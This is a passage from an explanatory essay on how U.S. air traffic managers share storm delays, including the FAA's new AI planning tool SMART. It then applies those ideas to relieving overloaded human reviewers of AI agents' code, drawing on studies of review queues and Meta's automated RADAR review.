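Delay also falls unevenly on long and short flights. A ground delay program may cover only flights from within a certain distance of the airport, or from certain centers, according to NBAA's *Ground Delay Program (GDP)*. An AFP exempts flights already in the air, which often favors long flights.

Suppose 60 flights share 1,200 minutes of delay, an average of 20 minutes each. If 20 long flights are exempt and the total stays the same, the other 40 wait an average of 30 minutes each. A passenger from Pittsburgh may reasonably ask why a passenger from Los Angeles, whose flight uses the same airspace, doesn't share the delay.

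The usual reason for exempting long flights is that forecasts are less reliable for them. If the storm doesn't develop, a flight from Los Angeles may already have waited unnecessarily, while one from Pittsburgh may still be at the gate and can leave early. Exempting long flights therefore tends to reduce unnecessary delay, but it shifts delay to short flights.

Managers have to decide how far from the airport to draw the boundary. *Ground Delay Programs* (2004) treats this as an optimization problem of choosing the best set of flights to include by distance. Delgado and Prats (2013), in *Effect of Radii of Exemption on Ground Delay Programs*, studied the choice at Chicago O'Hare when flights can also absorb delay by cruising more slowly. Slower cruising would let long flights take a share of the delay without committing them to a wait at the gate, but the share would be small. At two or three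 minutes per hour of flight, a four-hour flight could absorb only 8 to 12 minutes.

### Airlines and private operators

Private operators had mixed results from the first season. AFPs resolved one of their old complaints by putting flights to Teterboro and White Plains that crossed the same line in the same queue. But *Airspace flow program passes test* (Thurber, 2006) reports that unscheduled arrivals may have waited longer than before AFPs. Damato said those delays should have been similar to everyone else's.

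Both could be true. If the old programs covered the main airline airports but not the smaller ones that business jets use, those jets had been avoiding part of the delay. Including them would lengthen their waits but spread the delay more fairly. Thurber gives no delay figures for either group, so this remains a possible explanation.

Damato suggested raising the floors of AFPs and lowering their ceilings so that business jets could fly under or over them. According to the FAA's 2020 plan, the agency normally refuses because the AFP lines are close to the Northeast's airports, and a jet that flew over one would soon have to descend through the traffic the program is meant to organize. The FAA expects this to make spacing harder and cause more holding and diversions. It considers individual exemptions on the day.

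In June 2008, the head of the airlines' trade association told a House subcommittee that business aviation was a significant contributor to delays, according to AIN's *DOT's congestion problem gets cool reception* (2008). He said flights not operated by air carriers made up 20 to 30 percent of instrument approaches at peak times in the airspace around New York.

That percentage covers 12 smaller airports as well as Newark, LaGuardia and Kennedy. It shows that private flights use a good deal of the controllers' time, but it doesn't measure how much runway space they take up at the three main airports. At LaGuardia they could take up very little, because a 2008 FAA order limited unscheduled flights to three takeoffs or landings an hour, compared with 75 for scheduled flights.

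Private pilots said the airlines already got priority. AOPA (2007) told the transportation secretary that controllers often restricted business jets to make room for airline arrivals at Newark. Neither side's claim shows who waited longer on storm days. To find out, the FAA would have to compare the delays of scheduled and unscheduled flights due at the same line at the same time, including those that filed late.

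## How much of the planning can software do?

Planning for a storm means forecasting how much traffic the airspace can take, proposing a plan, and deciding whether to use it. Before 2026, software helped with all three, but more with some than with others.

FAA software forecast the traffic in each sector, but managers had to adjust the sector's limit themselves when storms were coming. Lincoln Laboratory's experimental tools did estimate how much capacity a storm would remove. Software was less help in proposing plans. The Flight Schedule Monitor could show the delays a program rate would cause, but a manager had to suggest the rate first.

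People decided whether to run an AFP and chose its line and rate. The software then calculated how long each flight would wait. Airlines could accept thousands of these automatic decisions because they knew the rule behind them and could check the results against the schedule. There is no agreed rule for choosing the line, rate or hours.

### A forecast for each departure

The Route Availability Planning Tool (RAPT) is an example of software that helps with a decision without making it. Lincoln Laboratory began testing it in New York in 2002. RAPT calculates which departure routes will still be open when aircraft reach a moving storm, which managers there previously had to work out themselves.

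For each route, the tool evaluates departures at five-minute intervals over the next half hour. It calculates where each flight would be, minute by minute, and checks the forecast of rain and storm height for that place and time. It then colors each departure time red if storms will block the route, yellow if they will partly block it, dark green if the weather will have little effect, and green if the route is clear. The display also shows where the blockage is and how tall the storms are.

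Suppose a storm will cover a point 20 minutes' flying time from the runway between 4:15 and 4:30 p.m. At 4:00 the radar shows a clear route, but a flight leaving then would reach the point at 4:20, so RAPT marks that departure red. A flight leaving at 4:15 would get there at 4:35, after the storm has moved on, so RAPT marks it green. A manager looking only at the radar might release the first flight and stop the second.

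Researchers evaluated RAPT on 11 storm days and estimated that it saved 8,800 hours of delay a year. That is a large saving for a tool that dealt only with New York departures. Spread over the 57 days in 2008 when New York Center put its severe weather avoidance plan into effect, it would come to about 154 hours a day, compared with about 1,200 hours of total delay across the country on each of the two storm days in 2017 described earlier. The estimate may be right, because one reopened route can release a long line of waiting aircraft, but 11 days is a small sample for a yearly figure. The estimate is also dated, because traffic, forecasts and the tool have all changed.

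RAPT saves time only if somebody acts on what it shows. A route can turn green and stay closed because managers are busy elsewhere, so Lincoln Laboratory added a timer that shows how long each route has been clear since the storm left. The laboratory also adapted RAPT for Chicago, and a later prototype combined the route forecasts with predictions of demand for each route. The 2008 throughput model for AFPs used RAPT's method of calculating blockage.

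### The new system

In June 2026 the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence to supply software for planning air traffic nationwide. The 12-year contract is worth $875 million, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). Pawlyk's *DOT awards AI contract for air traffic control modernization* (2026) reported that the company beat two much larger bidders, Palantir and Thales.

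The contract covers two systems. One of them, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), will replace the Traffic Flow Management System, which the Command Center uses now, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Picks ASI For Air Traffic Management Software*. FMDS will combine flight plans, airline schedules and aircraft positions to estimate traffic and capacity. The FAA also expects it to plan very local reroutes around storms, much as RAPT helps managers do in New York. The agency's announcement doesn't mention RAPT, so it isn't clear whether FMDS will replace it.

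The other system is SMART, which the FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. It uses artificial intelligence to predict traffic and find places where demand will exceed capacity, then recommends routes and departure times to avoid the problem. SMART is already in use, and PhocusWire reports that it will draw on FMDS once that system is running.

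Part of the expected benefit is having the information in one place. Weather, airport capacity and other data are in separate systems, and the FAA says its staff often have to use many screens and spreadsheets to find them. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said that no FAA facility had a unified view of the whole national airspace, according to Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). Giving everyone the same information could prevent some arguments on planning calls, even if the forecasts were no better.

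Officials have given different accounts of how far ahead SMART will predict. The FAA's June announcement refers to days, weeks and even months, and FLYING's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reports a vision of predictions up to six months ahead. At the launch, officials gave a range of hours or days, according to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026).

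The longer ranges make sense for schedules, because airlines publish them months in advance. If airlines schedule 70 flights to cross a line in one hour, but only 60 can cross it in good weather, software can find the problem in the spring and suggest moving ten of them. It cannot predict that early where a thunderstorm will be on a particular afternoon in July. The planners' main storm map covers only the next eight hours, so they will still have to make the hardest decisions about AFPs on the day.

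Long-range planning could still make storm days easier by leaving more spare capacity. A commentator quoted by PhocusWire expected weather delays to stay more local, but thought passengers might sometimes have fewer flights to choose from because airlines couldn't schedule as many through airspace that storms often disrupt. Passengers would then have less choice even on days without storms.

### Who approves a proposal

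FAA specialists at a SMART center in Washington review the software's recommendations first. They send the ones they support to the Command Center, which passes them to the facilities that control the affected airspace. Local managers then decide whether to act on them (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route*). Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

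This arrangement leaves each center with roughly the power it had before. When Indianapolis Center refused extra traffic in July 2017 because it had storms of its own, no national forecast would have increased its capacity. A local manager may also know about a problem that isn't in the data. But a plan that relies on four centers can fail if one of them refuses, so centers still need to agree to SMART's proposals, as they do in advance for playbook routes.

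Three layers of review also take time. The delay matters little for a proposal made two days ahead, but a storm can change a sector's capacity in 15 to 30 minutes. A recommendation could be out of date before a local manager sees it, unless the FAA has a faster procedure for urgent cases.

### The first weeks

The FAA introduced SMART quickly. On 16 June an agency adviser said it was on track for deployment in September, although key details of what it would do were still undefined, according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). The adviser called the plan a "bounded introduction", limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above.

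The FAA began using SMART on 21 September for flights at the three main airports around Washington and Baltimore. It then extended the software to Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami Centers, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), which quotes other news reports. On 10 November the agency announced it was expanding SMART to all 22 centers, including the 20 in the contiguous United States.

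By then, the FAA said, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports these figures but doesn't explain how the agency calculated them. The agency might have compared the new routes with those the airlines had filed, for example, or with those managers would have arranged without SMART. Controllers often give pilots shortcuts anyway, so the second comparison could show much smaller savings.

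Even at face value, the savings so far are small. Over 50 days, 180 flights, or fewer than four a day, saved a total of 30 hours. At the airlines' average operating cost for 2024, those 1,800 minutes are worth about $180,000. These early results can't justify a 12-year contract, but they are also a poor measure of its value, since SMART covered only part of the country and FMDS has yet to replace the old system.

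The results also come from a different problem from the one AFPs address. A flight that saves both time and fuel has usually taken a shorter path, whereas a flight sent around a storm usually burns more fuel. Finding unused airspace is useful, but it doesn't show that SMART can calculate how many flights managers should hold when there is too little airspace for everyone. The software has hardly been tested on this, because New York Center's storm forecasting season ends in September. Its first full test on thunderstorms will be in the summer of 2027.

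According to Slashdot, the only individual case the FAA described to *The Dallas Morning News* was also a shortcut, for a cargo flight into Dallas-Fort Worth. The agency did not identify the flight, so outsiders can't check what happened.

More than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA in October to pause the program. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and knew of no effort to train staff on the tool (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART had to meet before the FAA used it nationwide. If the 90 days began at launch, they would end on 20 December, but the FAA announced the national expansion on day 50. According to Ryan, that announcement did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

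The controllers' union says the FAA did not consult it on the design, testing or introduction of SMART, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). House Democrats have asked the Government Accountability Office to look into the program. Because SMART only makes recommendations, several people would have to accept a bad one before it affected a flight. Their training matters because they need to know when to distrust it. They also need time to check its recommendations, and the lawmakers pointed out that the FAA is already short of controllers.

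Rose (2026) reports in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that other critics accept that the tool may work but say it won't solve the bigger problems of air traffic control. The sector calculations described earlier support part of this criticism. Better planning can keep traffic within a controller's limit, but it can raise that limit only by reducing the controller's work, for example by preventing conflicts between aircraft.

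### What software can learn from past programs

Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases, seems well suited to choosing a program rate, but it is hard to decide what the software should learn from those cases. The FAA has run AFPs since 2006 and could supply the weather, traffic and rate for many of them.

Software could learn to imitate the managers by predicting the rate they would have chosen on a day with similar weather. It would also repeat their mistakes, such as the low rates that came from the old baselines and the high opening rates of 2007.

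Alternatively, the software could look for rates that led to good results, but the records contain only the results of the rates that managers chose. If they let through 90 flights an hour and no sector was overloaded, nobody knows whether 110 would have been safe. Software trained on these records could therefore favor low rates even when higher ones would have been safe and delayed fewer flights.

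A simulation can test 90, 100 and 110 flights on the same imaginary afternoon. The results depend on its designers' assumptions about controllers' workload, pilots' willingness to fly near storms and airlines' use of other routes. The best rate the software finds in the simulation is the best rate for real traffic only if those assumptions hold.

Software also has few comparable examples from which to learn how to choose rates. The FAA used the busiest AFP line on only 20 days in the summer of 2007, and the storms on those days varied in type and location. Software that predicts traffic has much more data, because every line produces a new count every 15 minutes, even on fair days. Software is therefore likely to improve faster at predicting traffic than at choosing rates.

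A fairer test would have the software record its forecast and proposed rate each morning of a storm season without showing them to the people who set the actual rate. Analysts could later check the forecast against the weather and look closely at days when the two rates were far apart. They still wouldn't know what would have happened under the software's rate, but they could rule out that managers had simply followed its advice. It would also be useful to know how many proposals SMART's reviewers reject and why, because the 180 reroutes include only proposals that people accepted.

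### What a better forecast would change

Better forecasts would weaken one of the airlines' main reasons for waiting. Suppose an early program delays each of an airline's flights by 20 minutes whether or not a storm develops, while waiting causes no delay if it doesn't and 50 minutes per flight if it does. The early program causes less delay on average only if the chance of a storm is above 40 percent. If the forecast is 35 percent every morning, the airline always prefers to wait. If better software could separate those mornings into some with an 80 percent chance and others with a 10 percent chance, the airline would accept an early program on a little over a third of them.

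Airlines would have to trust the software first, and one confident mistake, like the one Lincoln Laboratory's tool made on 15 June 2017, could make that harder. Robinson's team expected an objective capacity estimate to make realistic rates easier to accept, but that depends on everyone in the negotiation being able to see that past estimates were right.

Some reasons for waiting would remain even if the forecast were perfect. If the Command Center issues an AFP late, long flights that have already left are exempt, so an airline with many such flights gains from the late decision.

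If forecasters knew that the airspace could take exactly 100 flights an hour, an airline could no longer argue for a rate of 110 by calling the forecast too pessimistic. But people would still have to divide the 100 between arrivals and departures, and between flights on their usual routes and those rerouted from blocked ones. Software can calculate how each division affects total delay, but people have to judge whether a smaller total justifies a longer wait for passengers at a small airport.

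A shared forecast can also cause congestion. If every airline learns at 10 a.m. that the route through Washington Center will be clear, many may file it, and by 3 p.m. it may be full of traffic even though the weather forecast was right. SMART would need to count the detouring flights, as the collaborative trajectory options program does, and update its advice as airlines respond to it.

Airlines have reasons both to want SMART and to watch it closely. Their trade association welcomed the system in the FAA announcement, saying that airlines wanted more efficient routes and more predictable information about capacity. According to *FAA picks ASI for $875M airspace system* (Pope, 2026), airlines are also paying attention because SMART could influence which flights the FAA moves, slows or reroutes. Air Space Intelligence says that Alaska, Delta and United already use its planning software. Their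 competitors may want to see the rule SMART uses to choose which flights to move, as they can see the rule for ordering slots in an AFP.

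## Could overloaded human reviewers of AI work be relieved in the same way?

Several people have to approve a SMART recommendation before it affects a flight, which is manageable while the software reroutes only a few flights a day. In other fields, AI agents (programs that carry out whole tasks with little supervision) already produce work faster than people can check it.

The best evidence comes from software. A programmer submits changes as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before they go into the product. AI agents now write many pull requests, but people still do most of the reviewing.

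### Longer queues

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used work records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times or not at all. Firms that adopted agents submitted 23 percent more pull requests and 30 percent more lines of code. Their finished work rose only slightly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision.

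*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes a November update of the study. In that update, the time from submission to approval rose by 56 percent after firms adopted agents. Changes waited about 60 percent longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5 percent longer. Firms also moved people into reviewing, putting an estimated 43 percent more labor into review and 23 percent less into coding.

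Meta has a similar problem with code review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer rose 51 percent in a year, mostly because of agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

The evidence from science is less direct. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science* (2026), who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week but left them with a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Nearly half of those who saved time spent over a quarter of that time checking the AI's output, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). These are the scientists' own estimates, and some of the backlog may be waiting for laboratory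 equipment rather than human review.

### What reviewers miss

The number of errors that overloaded reviewers miss is harder to measure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56 percent said keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22 percent said it had become easier. In a smaller group, 47 percent said they now more often fell short of the thorough review they wanted, and 19 percent said they did so less often.

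*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of each of 400 people who had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public projects. The approval rate rose from 30 to 37 percent, while the median time before a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The number of comments per review fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenths of their reviews.

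The reviewers may have become careless, or the agents may have improved. Approval rates for code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient with everyone. But Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, so they could not tell how many of the extra approvals were mistakes.

The update that Woodruff describes seems to point the other way, since comments per change rose by 39 percent after firms adopted agents and bug reports did not change significantly. Both results could be right, because reviewers may comment more when agents first arrive and less as they get used to them. Firms that pay for software to analyze their engineering may also be more disciplined than the average public project. None of these studies measured how the share of missed errors changes as a reviewer's workload grows.

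### Matching the parts

These studies do not appear to compare reviewers with air traffic sectors. The nearest parallel is a remark by Yu and colleagues that people pay less attention to aviation checklists with repetition. The matches in the table are therefore an analogy, useful as a source of ideas to try but not as evidence that they would work.

| Air traffic | Review of AI work |
|---|---|
| A sector and its controller | A reviewer, or a team with one queue |
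| The sector's limit | The number of tasks the reviewer can check properly in an hour |
| A flow constrained area | A kind of task that overloads the same reviewers, such as changes to a payment system |
| A playbook route | An agreed alternative, such as another team, an automated check or a smaller task that needs less review |
| The centers along the route | The people responsible for the alternative, who have to agree to take the work |

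The smaller task is the least obvious alternative. If an agent rewrites a payment system and renames 200 files in one pull request, a reviewer has to read all of it. If the agent submits the renaming separately, an automated check can handle it and the reviewer can concentrate on the payment system. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 18 percent of developers had used or seen a rule that blocked pull requests above a certain size or complexity.

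Meta already uses a system called RADAR to divert some code changes to an automated check. RADAR first checks whether the person or program that wrote the change is eligible. It then estimates the risk that the change will cause a failure in a live product. If the risk is too high, the change goes to a person. Otherwise, an AI reviewer reads the change and accepts it only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code. The change must also pass automated tests.

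As with a playbook reroute, much of the agreement is reached in advance. When a program makes the same fixed edit in many places, engineers can approve the program once, and RADAR then accepts its changes without an AI review of each one. AI agents that follow a standard set of instructions qualify only if, over the previous 60 days, changes made under those instructions caused no failures in live products and engineers reversed or rejected few of them. Each part of the company can also set its own risk threshold.

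RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes to Meta's code and merged more than 331,000 of them. Adams and colleagues report that its median review took 35 percent less time than the median human review.

### Twenty tasks an hour

Suppose agents produce 20 tasks an hour (one every three minutes) and a pool of reviewers can check 12 an hour (one every five minutes). Each task waits two minutes longer than the one before it. The twentieth waits 38 minutes, and at the end of the hour eight tasks are still waiting.

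A second pool has room for five tasks an hour, or one every 12 minutes. If managers send it every fourth task, the diverted tasks arrive exactly when it can take them. The table shows what happens to the 20 tasks from the first hour.

| | First pool only | Both pools |
|---|---|---|
| Checks started within the hour | 12 | 17 |
| Tasks waiting at the end of the hour | 8 (tasks 13 to 20) | 3 (tasks 17, 18 and 19) |
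| Longest wait | 38 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Total wait | 380 minutes | 120 minutes |

Tasks 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 go to the second pool and don't wait, which saves 110 minutes in total. The other 15 tasks move up, as flights do when others leave an AFP queue, and their combined wait falls by 150 minutes.

The queue still grows by three tasks an hour. Sending all eight surplus tasks to the second pool would move the growing queue there, as can happen in a sector that receives rerouted flights. Managers need a third option for the remaining three tasks, or they have to slow the agents down.

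The example also assumes that the second pool can do the work. If that pool can do only three of the 20 tasks, the first pool's queue grows by five an hour and the second pool has two unused places.

### Choosing what to divert

Sending every fourth task to the second pool keeps the arithmetic simple, but it ignores differences between the tasks. Researchers have studied an alternative called "learning to defer", in which software learns which cases a model should decide and which should go to a person, based on which is more likely to be right.

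Many earlier methods for dividing cases between a model and human experts treated each case separately. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that if one expert is better than the model and all the other experts, such a method sends that person every case. Their system, designed for checking possible financial fraud, limits how many cases each person gets.

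The system has three parts. One model estimates how likely a case is to be fraud, and another estimates how likely each expert is to judge it correctly. A third program then assigns a whole batch of cases at once. In simplified form, it chooses the values of *x* that minimize

$$\sum_i\sum_j c_i\,p_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

Here *x<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if case *i* goes to decider *j*, who may be a person or the model, and 0 otherwise. *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the chance that this decider gets the case wrong, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the loss from a mistake. As in assigning flights, each case goes to exactly one decider, and each decider has a limited capacity, as a sector does.

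Suppose an expert has time for only one of two cases. On the first, the model is wrong 10 percent of the time and the expert 2 percent, so expert review lowers the chance of a mistake by 8 percentage points. On the second, the model is wrong 40 percent of the time and the expert 15 percent, a reduction of 25 points. The second case goes to the expert, even though the expert is more accurate on the first. If a mistake on the first case does five times as much harm, the first goes to the expert instead, because 5 times 8 is more than 25.

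Alves and colleagues tested the system with different teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, each with a limited workload. On average, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent. They simulated the analysts because real records with decisions from several experts are rare and expensive to collect. The result shows that the system can make better use of a team whose errors follow the researchers' assumptions, but not how much it would help real reviewers. In its basic form, the system estimates an analyst's errors from the case and the analyst, and does not account for fatigue.

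Two features would suit the review of AI work. Managers set each person's capacity when they assign cases, so the software doesn't need retraining when someone is on leave. The researchers also train the model on all cases, including those that would normally go to people, because it may have to decide those too when no one is available.

Mao and colleagues (2024) set a fixed penalty for each case the software sends to a given expert. This discourages the software from overusing the best experts. Alves and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty works poorly when the number of available experts changes during the day.

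*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that methods published in 2025 and 2026 added limits on workload or resources but still learned mostly from past records. Its own method learns how good each decider is as results come in, and keeps each one within a long-run limit. Learning during the work could help when an AI checker is updated often. But a reviewer with a long-run limit of 12 tasks an hour could get 20 in one hour and four in the next, so teams would need an hourly limit too. None of these methods appears to have been tested with people who review AI agents' work.

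### A weaker check

Controllers watch a rerouted aircraft all the way and apply the same separation rules on the new route, but a diverted task may be checked less well. Another team may not know the work well, and in the firms Woodruff describes, people already familiar with the code did 83 percent of the reviews. An AI reviewer may also miss things, and more than half of the developers Newman and colleagues asked said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time.

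Meta's engineers reversed changes that had gone through RADAR a third as often as other changes, and the rate of failures in live products was one-fiftieth as high. But RADAR chooses changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. In an example Adams and colleagues give of how the risk score works, the riskiest 10 percent of changes include 60 percent of those that cause failures. A change in that group would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause a failure as a change outside it, even if both had the same review. To judge the automated check, Meta would have to compare changes with the same risk score.

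But some automated checks are stronger than human ones. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of results written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Diverting a proof to that check loses little, provided someone confirms that the formal statement matches the intended claim, but most tasks have no equivalent check.

For the rest, it makes more sense to compare the alternative with the review an overloaded person would actually give than with an ideal one. A team could make this comparison by also sending a random sample of diverted tasks to its usual reviewers, without telling them which tasks had already passed, and counting the errors that only one of the checks found. This would use some of the reviewer time that diversion freed, but without it the team would have little idea how much review quality it was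 losing.

### Short notice

Airlines file most flights early enough for the Command Center to count them before they take off. But an AI agent can create and finish a task within minutes, so managers may not know how much work reviewers will receive in the next hour.

Reviewers can plan for kinds of task, as the Playbook does for recurring situations. They may not know when an agent will next update a software library, but they can agree beforehand who will check the update. Software can also sort tasks as soon as they arrive. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a model that uses details such as file type and the size of the change to predict which pull requests will take a lot of effort to review. Among 33,707 pull requests, the 20 percent it ranked highest included 69 percent of the high-effort ones. However, a change that takes little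 effort to review can still be risky, because even one line can do serious damage.

Advance notice also matters less for tasks than for flights, because a queued task burns no fuel and can move to another pool of reviewers at any time until someone starts checking it. The reviewers in the second pool still need notice, since they have other work.

### More room, more work

When a queue gets shorter, people may give their agents more to do. In the example, the second pool slows the queue's growth from eight tasks an hour to three. If the agents' owners respond by starting five more tasks an hour, the queue again grows by eight. Airlines can add flights too, but they need aircraft, crews and months of planning, while a team may be able to start another agent in seconds.

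The extra work may still be worth having. The two pools now check 17 tasks an hour instead of 12, so more work gets finished even though the reviewers are no less busy. The study that Woodruff summarizes projects that software output will rise 58 percent by 2031 if reviewing stays at its current pace, and 341 percent if it speeds up as fast as coding. Those figures are five-year model projections, but they show why a firm might want more review capacity even if the queue never disappears.

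Diverting work will relieve reviewers only if new work is also limited. Meta limits how many changes each set of agent instructions can send through RADAR each day without human review. The limit is at most 2,000 for high-volume uses with good safety records, and it works more like the rate in an airspace flow program than a reroute.

### Who chooses the check

An airline that takes a longer route pays for the extra fuel and gets the same separation from other aircraft. But a team that sends its work to an easier check saves time, and other people may have to deal with the mistakes months later. One developer told Newman and colleagues that coworkers in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review".

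Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Of these, 47 percent said their organizations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written, and only 14 percent said their organizations had clear, consistently applied standards for AI-generated code. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in showing that review was a problem. The survey also doesn't show how many of the organizations had people check the code.

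The best safeguard is to prevent whoever wants the approval from choosing the check. A team that listed the checks it would accept and how burdensome each would be, as an airline does with routes in a collaborative trajectory options program, would have a reason to put the easiest one first. At Meta, fixed rules decide which changes are eligible, and a set of agent instructions that causes a failure loses its record of safe use. The same pressure can still lead to looser rules. Meta relaxed one risk threshold so that half of the changes could qualify instead of a quarter, which let the automated check approve more of them. Someone other than the teams waiting for approval should therefore decide when to relax a threshold, and should see the results of the random checks first.

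The second pool's right to refuse work, like a center's, only partly solves the problem. It protects the pool from having too much to check, but a pool that approves everything quickly has no reason to refuse.

### A shortage that lasts

Flights held during a storm can leave once it passes, but reviewers may never get a quiet period. In the example, even with the second pool, three tasks an hour are left over, or 24 after an eight-hour day. The first pool could clear them in two hours if the agents stopped. Without those two hours each day, 120 tasks will be waiting after a five-day week.

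A lasting shortage of reviewers calls for more capacity, just as the FAA split an overloaded Jacksonville sector instead of permanently rerouting flights around it. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study were already moving people from coding to reviewing, but they can do this only as fast as those people learn the code, so diverting work could be useful in the meantime.

Some diversions could also become permanent. If an automated check catches as many errors in routine updates as human reviewers do, there is no reason to send the updates back to people when the queue gets shorter. Unlike an afternoon storm, a shortage that lasts for months gives a team time to find this out.

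The agreed alternatives would need upkeep, as playbook routes do, because a check that suited one version of an agent may miss the next version's errors. Managers would also have to keep measuring how much their reviewers can handle, or their figures could become as outdated as the FAA's old baselines. Counting approvals would not be enough, because the reviewers that Yu and colleagues followed approved more and commented less as they gained experience. A pool that once checked 12 tasks an hour might later approve 15 but still be able to check only 12 properly.
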